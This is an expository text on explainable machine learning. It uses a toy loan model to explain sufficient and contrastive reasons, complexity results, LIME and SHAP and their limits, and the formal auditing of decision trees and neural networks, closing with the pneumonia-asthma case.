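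The number of contrastive reasons is far smaller, because each path to a different decision supplies at most one. A computer can therefore list them all in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the tree's size. On the "adult" dataset, one prediction had more than 10²⁵ sufficient reasons, while no prediction had more than 470 contrastive ones. By the hitting-set argument, all the sufficient reasons can be derived from the contrastive ones, although doing so would take far too long.

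If a decision has billions of sufficient reasons, whoever explains it can choose which one to give. Even with the loan model, the lender can tell the applicant with 6 points about the missed payment and not mention the debts and the new job, or the other way round. Either explanation would be true but would leave out something the applicant might want to know.

Audemard and colleagues propose summarizing the whole collection instead. They call a fact necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason, relevant if it appears in at least one, and irrelevant if it appears in none. A computer can sort the facts this way in polynomial time, without listing the reasons. A second digit image had 19,115,685 sufficient reasons, but only 6 necessary facts and 94 relevant ones. For the loan applicant with 5 points, the missed payment is necessary and the other two facts are irrelevant. For the applicant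 with 6 points, all three facts are relevant and none is necessary.

### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use such questions to compare kinds of model. They call one kind more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if answering that question takes a computer fundamentally less work. They consider four questions, each of which has an easy answer for the loan applicant with 6 points:

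- What is the smallest number of facts that must change to alter the decision? (Two, for example M and D.)
- What is the smallest number of facts that fix the decision? (One, namely M.)
- Does a given set of facts fix the decision? (For {D}, no.)
- If some facts stay fixed, how many of the possible cases get a particular decision? (With high debts fixed, the lender refuses three of the four possible applicants.)

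They compare decision diagrams, linear models and neural networks. A decision diagram is like a tree except that its branches can rejoin, so every tree is also a decision diagram. The linear models multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold, as the loan model does with its points.

| Question | Trees and decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
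|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that alter the decision | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Fewest facts that fix the decision | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Whether a given set fixes the decision | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Number of cases with a given decision | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" problems are the easy ones. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample, such as an applicant who shares the given facts but gets a different decision. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, because even checking a proposed solution can mean solving a coNP-complete problem, such as confirming that a handful of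 facts determines a network's decision. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, and computer scientists widely believe they are the hardest of these.

Linear models do well on the first three questions because their features can be ranked by how much they contribute to the decision. For the applicant with 6 points, the missed payment contributes most to the refusal, then the debts, then the job. Taking these facts in order until they guarantee 3 points gives the smallest set that guarantees the refusal. Reversing them in the same order until the score falls below 3 gives the fewest changes that alter the decision. The questions in a tree can't be ranked this way, because the importance of each depends on the answers to the others.

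Counting is hard for linear models because many combinations of weights can add up to about the same total. But Barceló and colleagues show that it is easy if the weights are small whole numbers, as they are in most point scores that people use by hand. Approximate counting is also easy for linear models, though not for neural networks.

The NP-complete entry for trees is consistent with the quick method for removing redundancy, because that method ends with a set from which no more facts can be removed, but a different set might have fewer facts. For the applicant with 6 points, trying to drop M first would leave {D, J}, while trying to drop it last would leave {M}. In practice, the difference is usually small. On 11 of the 12 datasets for which Audemard and colleagues report detailed results, the quick method's reasons had the same median length as the shortest possible ones. On the other,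 the quick method's median was 14 facts and the shortest possible median was 13.

### What the comparison says about human understanding

On most of the questions, the table matches the common opinion that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. It doesn't show which of the two simpler kinds is better overall, since counting is easier for trees but finding the fewest facts is easier for linear models. Barceló and colleagues also found that, by a finer measure of difficulty and under some technical assumptions, finding the fewest changes is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36.

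They do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, and they note that most definitions refer to human readers. They also point out that the measure covers only the worst case and depends on the questions asked.

The categories also describe only how the work grows as models get larger, not how much work a particular model takes. The census tree, with 5,101 nodes, is in the same column as the loan tree. A neural network with three yes-or-no inputs is in the hard column, but anyone could list its answers for all eight possible inputs and find the reasons from the list. Even for large models, the hard cases may be uncommon. Finding every shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard for trees, yet Audemard and colleagues did it for all the decisions they tested on 87 of their 90 datasets.

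The table is therefore better evidence about which explanations software can reliably produce than about what readers will understand. The two are connected, since people can only use an explanation if someone can produce it. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites several studies in which reasons of this kind helped people predict a model's behavior more than a list of importance scores did.

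### Realistic cases, curves and probabilities

Later work has shown that these results depend on details that the original table leaves out, such as the range of cases a reason has to cover. Under the strict definition, a sufficient reason must guarantee the decision for every combination of the other inputs, including combinations that never occur. If every real applicant in a new job also had high debts, a new job would be enough for refusal in practice. But {J} would not be a sufficient reason, because it would also have to guarantee refusal for imaginary applicants with new jobs and low debts.

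Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, discuss a similar problem with a tree that classifies images as 0 or 1. Changing the pixels outside a proposed reason can produce an image that isn't a digit, and the tree's answer for that image may disqualify the reason. Considering only realistic images would avoid this, but it requires a second model to recognize them. Recognizing a realistic image can be much harder than telling a 0 from a 1, so the second model may have to be a large neural network. Although a white box algorithm such as this tree can be easy to explain over all possible inputs, Amir and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient reason becomes NP-hard when such a network is used to restrict the inputs to realistic ones.

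The shape of the curves in an additive model can also affect how hard it is to find the fewest facts that fix a decision. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) compares smooth curves with curves that come from neural networks or collections of trees. If each feature has only a few possible values, the task takes polynomial time with any of these curves. If the features can take any value in a continuous range, it stays easy for smooth curves but becomes hard for the others, because checking that a set of facts fixes the decision requires the highest and lowest points of each curve. A computer can find these points by trying every value when there are only a few, but not when there are infinitely many. A person looking at a plot of the curve can usually see roughly where they are, so this hardness may matter less to a reader than to someone who needs a proof.

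The same paper considers whether a feature can ever change the outcome. This is not always obvious, even from a published rule. If the lender lowered its threshold from 3 points to 2, a missed payment or high debts would each be enough for refusal, and the single point for a new job could never make a difference, though it would still appear in the rule and in every trace. This is easy to see with three features, but for additive models with many features, deciding whether a feature is irrelevant in this way is coNP-complete, even if each feature has only a few possible values.

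Computer scientists have also relaxed the demand for certainty, because strict sufficient reasons are often too long to be useful. They look instead for a set of facts that preserves the decision with a probability of at least, say, 90%. These explanations are shorter but harder to find, because adding a fact can make the decision less likely. In the loan model, the applicant with no missed payments, high debts and a new job is refused. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the probability of refusal is 5/8, or 62.5%, with no facts fixed. Fixing the fact that she missed no payments lowers it to 25%. Under the strict definition, adding a fact never weakens the guarantee, so dropping facts one at a time leads to a set with no unnecessary facts. With probabilities that method can fail, and finding even one set from which no facts can be removed without falling below the threshold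 is NP-hard for decision trees.

Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that the difficulty disappears for explanations of the model as a whole. Their measure is the probability that a random applicant's decision stays the same when some features are kept and the others are redrawn. For the loan model, it is about 53% if no features are kept, 81% if only M is, 87.5% if M and D are, and 100% if all three are. Because this probability is averaged over all applicants, keeping another feature never lowers it, so dropping features one at a time works again. They show that this procedure takes polynomial time for trees, and even for neural networks if the applicants come from a fixed dataset. A lender could therefore learn efficiently which few features account for most of its decisions, while a short explanation of this kind for one applicant might still be too hard to compute.

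Researchers have built tools for explaining individual decisions even though the problem is hard in the worst case. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) describes how to convert a random forest, which combines the answers of many trees and is usually much harder to read than a single tree, into a graph from which a computer can list all the sufficient reasons for a decision. The listing is fast relative to the size of the graph, so the method is most useful for forests whose graphs stay reasonably small.

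## Explaining a decision after it has been made

A sufficient reason comes with a guarantee, but it can take too long to compute for a large neural network. Developers therefore often use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has made a decision. Many such methods need only black-box access. They submit variations of a case to the model, record its outputs, and summarize the pattern as one number per feature.

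The two standard methods are LIME and SHAP. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Nobody needs either method for the loan model, but it is a good place to try them because anyone can compare the numbers they produce with the rule.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) imitates a complex model in the neighborhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

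1. Perturb the input, for example by deleting random words from a text or graying out patches of an image.
2. Query the model on each of these variations.
3. Fit a surrogate model to the answers, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and count the variations closest to the original case most heavily.

The third step looks for the surrogate g that makes this sum as small as possible, subject to a limit on how complicated g may be:

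Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the model's answer for the variation z, and g(z) is the surrogate's. The weight π(z) is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between z and the original case, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as d grows. On a laptop in 2016, LIME took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes to explain one by an image network.

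For the loan model, let 1 stand for refusal and 0 for approval. If all eight kinds of applicant count equally, the best-fitting surrogate is

0.75M + 0.25D + 0.25J

Because the eight cases are balanced, each coefficient is the difference between two refusal rates. The lender refuses three of the four kinds of applicant with high debts and two of the four without high debts, a difference of 0.25. It refuses all four kinds with a missed payment and one of the four without one, a difference of 0.75.

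For the applicant with 5 points, who has a missed payment and high debts but no new job, the surrogate gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. This is the right answer, but a quarter of it comes from debts that made no difference. With equal weights, every other applicant would get the same three coefficients, so the coefficients describe the model in general rather than this decision.

LIME's distance weights are meant to fix that. If each difference from the applicant divides a case's weight by four, the coefficients become 0.84 for the missed payment, 0.04 for debts and 0.16 for the job. As the neighborhood shrinks further, they approach 1, 0 and 0, correctly identifying the missed payment as the only fact whose change would reverse the refusal. But the same narrow neighborhood fails for the applicant with all three problems and 6 points. No single change would get that applicant a loan, so all three coefficients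 approach 0, as if none of the facts mattered. The explanation depends heavily on the width of the neighborhood, and Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights are a heuristic choice.

### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP divides the gap between the model's output for this case and its average output among the features. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, the average output is 5/8, because the lender refuses 5/8 of all possible kinds of applicant. This applicant was refused, so SHAP divides 1 − 5/8 = 3/8 among the features.

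Imagine someone who learns the applicant's facts one at a time and updates the probability of refusal after each. If the missed payment comes first, the probability jumps from 5/8 to 1, and nothing learned afterwards changes it. If the high debts come first, the probability rises only to 3/4, and the other facts account for the rest. Each feature's credit thus depends on the order, and SHAP takes the average over all possible orders:

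| Order of learning | Missed payment | High debts | No new job |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, D, J | +3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| M, J, D | +3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| D, M, J | +1/4 | +1/8 | 0 |
| D, J, M | +1/2 | +1/8 | −1/4 |
| J, M, D | +1/2 | 0 | −1/8 |
| J, D, M | +1/2 | 0 | −1/8 |
| **Average** | **5/12** | **1/24** | **−1/12** |

The averages add up to 3/8, as they should. In general, for n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

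φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that does not include i. The value v(S) is the output someone would expect if they knew only the values of the features in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee show that only one way of assigning such numbers has three desirable properties: the numbers add up to the model's output, a feature missing from the case is assigned zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also show that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values with a particular choice of weights. The main practical obstacle is that the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature, so the software usually estimates the values by sampling. For collections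 of decision trees, a fast method computes the values exactly.

### What question the numbers answer

The high debts get a credit of 1/24 even though the missed payment alone settled the decision. This credit comes from the two orders in which someone learns about the debts first, when they are evidence that the lender will refuse. Once the missed payment is known, the debts add no further evidence. The 1/24 is therefore how much learning about the debts raises the probability of refusal, averaged over the orders in which someone might learn the facts. The surrogate's 0.25 is how much more often the lender refuses applicants with high debts, across all kinds of applicant. An applicant would more likely want to know whether lower debts would have gotten her the loan. They would not have, but neither number shows this.

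The numbers also depend on which output is being explained. When applied to the score instead of the decision, SHAP gives 1.5 to the missed payment, 1 to the debts and −0.5 to the job. These add up to 2, the difference between the applicant's 5 points and the average of 3. The debts now get two-thirds as much credit as the missed payment, and this accurately describes the score.

In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) suggest treating explanations as statistics that summarize a complicated function, much as an average summarizes a set of measurements. On this view, anyone who publishes an explanation method should state which human question its output answers. Bordt and colleagues complain that research papers rarely discuss this.

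Other researchers think SHAP has a more fundamental problem. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that exact Shapley values can give credit to features that appear in no sufficient reason, and none to features that do. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one.

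*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no features. The model returns 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the model returns −1/2 if the second is 0 and 3/2 if the second is 1. When both features are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, yet its Shapley value is 0 and the second's is 1/4. The first feature's value is 0 because two changes cancel. Learning the first feature before the second raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, and learning it after the second lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1.

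Their remedy keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the expected output with a test: v(S) is 1 if the facts in S guarantee the decision, and 0 otherwise. For the loan applicant with 5 points, this gives all the credit to the missed payment. For the applicant with 6 points, it gives 2/3 to the missed payment and 1/6 to each of the other facts. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under the old and new scores, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises, 0.37 for a linear model on the "adult" dataset and 0 for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is accurate for the digits result but hardly for the iris result.

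The corrected scores are hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for some very simple kinds of classifier, so no quick method can always give zero to exactly the irrelevant features. Decision trees are an exception, because a computer can quickly tell which of their features are relevant. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues therefore test the guarantee only on a sample of cases, which makes it much weaker.

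It seems too strong to call SHAP wrong, because it correctly computes the values it is defined to compute. People make a mistake when they read a value of zero as meaning that the feature had no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

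### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed. Following the language researchers Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what a person would expect. Suppose an image model recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. An explanation that highlights the dog's face would look convincing and be false. (The same doubt arises about the reasoning that a language model writes out along with its answer.)

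Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model. LIME aims for local faithfulness, a good match to the model near the case in question. Even that can fail if the model is highly nonlinear close to the case, because no weighted sum will fit it well. The equal-weight surrogate for the loan model has a similar problem, because a weighted sum cannot express that two facts matter only together. It gives 0.5, halfway between approval and refusal, to applicants with high debts and a new job but no missed payment, although the lender always refuses them. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend measuring how well the surrogate fits and showing the result to the user, which would at least reveal this failure.

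Unrealistic inputs cause a less visible problem. Perturbing features one by one can produce combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The training data contained nothing like this, so the model's output may reveal little about how it treats real people. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers have trained models that discriminate among real people but appear fair in LIME and SHAP explanations.

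One could restrict the calculation to realistic combinations, but SHAP can then give credit to features the model does not use. Suppose the lender sends a late-payment letter after every missed payment and at no other time, and its files record whether each applicant was sent one. The loan model does not use this record. If SHAP varies each feature independently, the letter gets a value of 0, as it should. If SHAP uses only combinations that occur, the letter is as informative as the missed payment, so the two share the credit equally. For the applicant with 5 points, each gets about 0.20, which makes the letter appear to be one of the two main causes of the refusal.

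Both versions are called SHAP. Lundberg and Lee define it with realistic combinations but often assume that the features are independent to simplify computation. The two versions agree only when that assumption is true, so a report that gives "the Shapley value" of a feature without naming the version is incomplete.

Testing faithfulness directly is also difficult. A common test deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the model's output changes a lot, but the deletions themselves create unrealistic inputs. Retraining the model without those features avoids this problem but takes much more computation. A less computationally demanding check replaces the model's parameters with random numbers. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot have depended on what the model learned, and Sarpong and Commey report that some popular methods for highlighting images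 failed in this way. Passing the check proves little, though, and different measures of faithfulness often rank the same methods differently.

### Methods that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools at work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan denial where two explanations disagreed about whether a past bankruptcy had counted for or against the denial.

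The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. Besides LIME and a version of SHAP, they included four methods that use gradients, which measure how the output responds to slight changes in each input. The results depended heavily on the kind of data:

- For a neural network trained on criminal records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.
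- For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.
- For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

Disagreement also tended to be at least as strong for neural networks as for simpler models. In a follow-up survey, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of the responses, people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite method, or did not know what to do.

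Explanations that disagree can both be correct. In the loan example, the surrogate's number for a new job is +0.25 and the Shapley value is −1/12, which counts as a disagreement under one of the study's measures because the signs differ. But the first number describes how a new job would affect refusal rates in general, and the second describes how this applicant's lack of a new job affects the expected outcome. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) observed the same difference in experiments that grouped people's ages into bands. When the grouping changed a prediction, SHAP's credit for age tended to change too, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.76. LIME's credit for age hardly changed (correlation about 0.10), which makes sense because LIME measures slopes, and a shift in the overall level does not alter a slope.

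Some disagreement is just noise. In the same experiments, random sampling alone made LIME's results for a single case vary 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. Sarpong and Commey therefore advise checking that two methods explain the same output, treat missing features in the same way and have run with enough samples before concluding that they really disagree. This advice is sensible for researchers but less helpful to an analyst who has to tell a customer by the afternoon whether the bankruptcy counted for or against the loan.

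### What feature attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these methods cannot answer some of the questions people use them for. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature's number depends only on its own curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

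Suppose a lender uses only income to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay. The estimate is 50% for someone who earns $40,000, and the average over all applicants is 40%. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its number to be the whole difference, +10 points. But the estimate could be rising or falling with income around $40,000, as long as the estimates at other incomes keep the average at 40%. The +10 therefore does not show whether a slightly higher income would improve the applicant's estimate.

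The general theorem takes any two ways that a model could behave near a case, such as rising or falling with income, and considers a user who tries to tell them apart from the attribution alone. Let the sensitivity be the chance of recognizing the first behavior that the user can count on for every model that has it, and let the specificity be the same for the second. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

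A coin flip achieves a total of 1. The result holds if the features can take many values and the class of models is flexible enough, as it is for most neural networks. It does not cover linear models, where attributions can be used to answer such questions, or the loan model, which has only eight possible inputs.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training neural networks on eight standard datasets. They changed one feature at a time in small steps, observed how the network's output changed, and compared the results with those inferred from the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying both which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables of data,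 but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

They suggest settling on a precise question and querying the model directly. To find out whether lower debts would help the applicant with 5 points, one can resubmit her application with lower debts. This works well for a specific question about a few features, but the number of queries grows quickly when many features might matter together.

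Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance to a model as a whole can be faithful to the model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features. Income and the ratio of debt to income, for example, carry much the same information, so one training run may produce a model that relies on income and the next an equally accurate model that relies on the ratio. A faithful ranking would change between the two runs, so a ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features tied. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

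They recommend retraining the model 25 or more times and ranking the features by their average importance scores. This reduces reversals to under 1% and produces ties where features are interchangeable. The averages are useful for learning what the data support, but less useful to a person refused by one particular model, since they may not describe that model. The instability in such cases comes from the models, so a faithful explanation ought to reflect it.

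### One reason fits many rules

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one decision, and many rules could have produced that decision for the reason given.

Suppose the loan model has a fourth yes-or-no feature, whether the applicant was born abroad, which the law forbids lenders to use. The lender truthfully tells the applicant with 5 points that a missed payment always leads to refusal. Four features give 16 kinds of applicant, and the lender's statement settles the outcome for the eight kinds with a missed payment. Each of the other eight could be approved or refused, so 2⁸ = 256 rules fit the statement. Only 2⁴ = 16 of them ignore birthplace. One of the other 240 is "refuse anyone who has missed a payment or was born abroad". Under that rule, the lender's explanation would still be true, and would even be a sufficient reason in the strict sense, but the lender would break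 the law every time it refused an applicant born abroad who had never missed a payment.

The applicant cannot rule out discrimination from the explanation alone. They would also have to know how the lender treats other people, especially pairs who differ only in birthplace. The count of 240 rules does not mean that discrimination is likely, because most of the rules are too strange for any lender to use.

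Attribution scores do not establish whether the lender used birthplace. A SHAP value of zero for this applicant would not rule it out, because the example from Létoffé and colleagues shows that a feature can get zero even when it determines the output. A value above zero would not prove that the lender used birthplace either, since the late-payment letter received a nonzero value without playing any part in the rule.

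All this assumes that the lender is honest. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) consider a company that runs its model on its own servers and wants to hide the real reasons for its decisions. They compare the company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for the color of their skin and tells them it was their shoes. They prove that a single explanation from such a service cannot guarantee that the decision was free of discrimination, even if the explanation matches everything the user can check about her own case. Collecting several explanations and looking for contradictions can expose the company in principle, but the chance of success was low in their experiments.

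### Finding faults and changing outcomes

Post-hoc explanations are more useful to a developer looking for faults than to an outsider who wants reassurance. A single case can be enough to show that something is wrong, but proving that a model never uses a feature takes evidence about all its decisions.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell whether newsgroup messages were about Christianity or atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of unseen messages. LIME's explanation for one message highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The model had partly learned to recognize headers, a flaw that its accuracy score did not reveal.

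LIME's numbers could be imprecise for this purpose, because they only had to point developers to something odd to check in the data. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. An occasional false lead does developers little harm, because they have the model and the data and can find out that it is false. Rudin, who argues against relying on explanations of black boxes in high-stakes decisions, is mainly concerned with people who cannot check explanations this way.

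Explanations can also help people whom a model has refused. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) lists consumers who want to know how a decision affects them among the main audiences for explanations, along with developers and regulators. If a lender cites a missed payment as the reason for refusing a loan and the applicant has never missed one, she knows which record to dispute without seeing the whole rule or proof that it is fair to everyone else.

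Someone who wants a different outcome next time needs a contrastive reason, a set of facts whose change would reverse the decision. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, connect such reasons with recourse, the steps a person can take to get a better result. A list of attributions is a poor substitute because, like the full trace, it could lead the applicant with 5 points to pay off debts that made no difference. The lender could prevent this by running her application twice more before writing to her. She is still refused when the run uses lower debts, but is approved when it leaves out the missed payment.

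## Auditing the logic of a model

A lender might claim that adding a risk factor never turns a refusal into an approval. A truthful explanation of one refusal can't confirm this, because it describes a single case and many different rules would fit that case. The claim covers every case, so checking it requires auditing the model's logic.

An audit needs four things:

- a standard, which people fix before the examination starts
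- a claim that a particular system meets the standard
- evidence for or against the claim that others can check
- an examiner who is independent of the system's makers

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, expresses a standard as a number g(f) that depends on the whole model f. The model complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For example, g(f) could be the model's largest error on any case in a set, minus the largest error allowed. The model then passes only if its error is within the limit on every case in the set, so a single case can show that it fails but not that it passes.

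Auditors vary in how independent they are of the organization they audit. Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, who belong to the organization, from external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not hire. Independence matters less when the evidence is complete and public than when it is confidential and readers have to trust the auditor. For example, anyone can recompute the loan model's eight decisions, so even an audit by the lender's own staff would be easy to verify.

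### Checking every case

The lender refuses five of the eight kinds of applicant. One of the five already has all three risk factors, so there is nothing to add. The other four give five comparisons:

| Refused applicant | Factor added | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debts and new job (3 points) | missed payment | 6 | refuse |
| Missed payment (3 points) | high debts | 5 | refuse |
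| Missed payment (3 points) | new job | 4 | refuse |
| Missed payment and new job (4 points) | high debts | 6 | refuse |
| Missed payment and high debts (5 points) | new job | 6 | refuse |

Adding two factors is the same as adding one and then the other, so the table covers that too. The claim is true.

There is also a shorter proof. Every factor adds points, so adding a factor cannot bring a score of 3 or more below 3. The same argument would work for a model with 130 features, which has too many possible cases to list. It also means that an auditor can look for violations by checking for minus signs. For example, if someone had typed −1 instead of 1 for a new job, an applicant with a missed payment would have 3 points and be refused, but the same applicant in a new job would have 2 points and get a loan.

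To audit a decision tree, the auditor checks its leaves, the endpoints where it gives a decision. Every possible case reaches exactly one leaf, so checking a finite number of leaves covers every case, even when income can take infinitely many values. For example, one standard might be that the lender must never refuse someone with low debts and no missed payments. The loan tree has two refusal leaves. Applicants can reach one only if they have missed a payment and the other only if they have high debts, so the tree meets the standard.

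A standard that compares two people takes more work to check, because the auditor may have to compare pairs of leaves. The census tree has 2,551 leaves, which make about 3.3 million pairs, so the auditor needs a computer to compare them, but the computer can do it easily.

Collections of trees are harder to audit than single trees. According to *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), B trees of depth d have 2^(d·B) combinations of paths, so for 100 trees of depth six, the number of combinations has 181 digits. Many of these are impossible because, for example, the same input value can't be below 0 in one tree and above 5 in another. Discarding the impossible combinations should often make a complete check practical, according to the paper.

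A more recent example uses the same argument as the shorter proof for the loan model. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) examines a model that adds up the outputs of 100 trees to predict whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. The standard is that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk. A solver, which is a program that either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists, took 480 seconds to check the whole model directly. But if no single tree's output ever falls as the shaking gets stronger, their sum can't fall either. Checking the trees one at a time took under a second each, and all 100 passed, which proves the claim for the whole model. (The shortcut works in only one direction. If one tree had failed, the others might still have made up for it.)

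This proof required white-box access to a model with a convenient structure, but the model did not have to be a white box algorithm, and nobody had to read its 100 trees.

Neural networks are usually harder to audit. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers networks built from ReLU units, a common type that passes on positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. For these networks, checking that an output never falls as an input rises is coNP-complete. So is checking counterfactual fairness, which compares how the network treats two linked versions of the same person. No known method can therefore do either check quickly for every network, although a solver may still succeed on a particular one.

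### Testing from outside

An auditor with only black-box access might submit n random applications and find no violation. If the true rate of violations is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model breaks a rule at rate p, the probability that n independent random queries show no violation is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so an auditor who finds no violations can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations without a single complication. After 3,000 queries with no violations, the upper limit is 0.1%, or 1,000 violations for a lender with a million applicants.

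Random testing is particularly bad at finding rules that rarely apply. Suppose the lender's program has an extra line that refuses everyone from a certain street, where one applicant in 10,000 lives. The chance that 3,000 random queries all miss that street is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. The auditor would need about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of including a resident. Someone reading the program would see the line immediately.

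The 3/n limit also applies only to the population that the queries came from, so it may not hold for real applicants if the auditor invented the ones in the queries. And it assumes that the system treats test queries like real ones. More generally, Casper and colleagues state that without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box. Even the eight queries in the loan example reveal the whole model only if the lender uses no facts beyond those three. If it also used addresses, eight queries with the same address would not show how it treats people who live elsewhere.

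Cen and Alur suggest that auditors choose each query based on earlier answers instead of sampling at random, which makes violations easier to detect without adding false alarms. For example, an auditor who suspects that addresses matter can submit two applications that differ only in the address. Different answers would show that the address affects the decision. This test works only if the auditor already suspects addresses and picks ones that the model treats differently.

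### The pneumonia model

Solvers and test queries help auditors who already know what to look for. Reading a model can also reveal problems that nobody thought to check for. For example, reading the pneumonia model revealed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trace the story back to the mid-1990s, when a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to the hospital and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.)

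The researchers also tried a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. In slides for a 2017 talk, *Transparent ML*, Caruana adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. But the researchers wanted to use the predictions to decide whom to admit. If a model rated asthmatic patients as low-risk, hospitals might have sent them home without the care that had made their risk low.

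The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant patients also got more aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that they could see and change.

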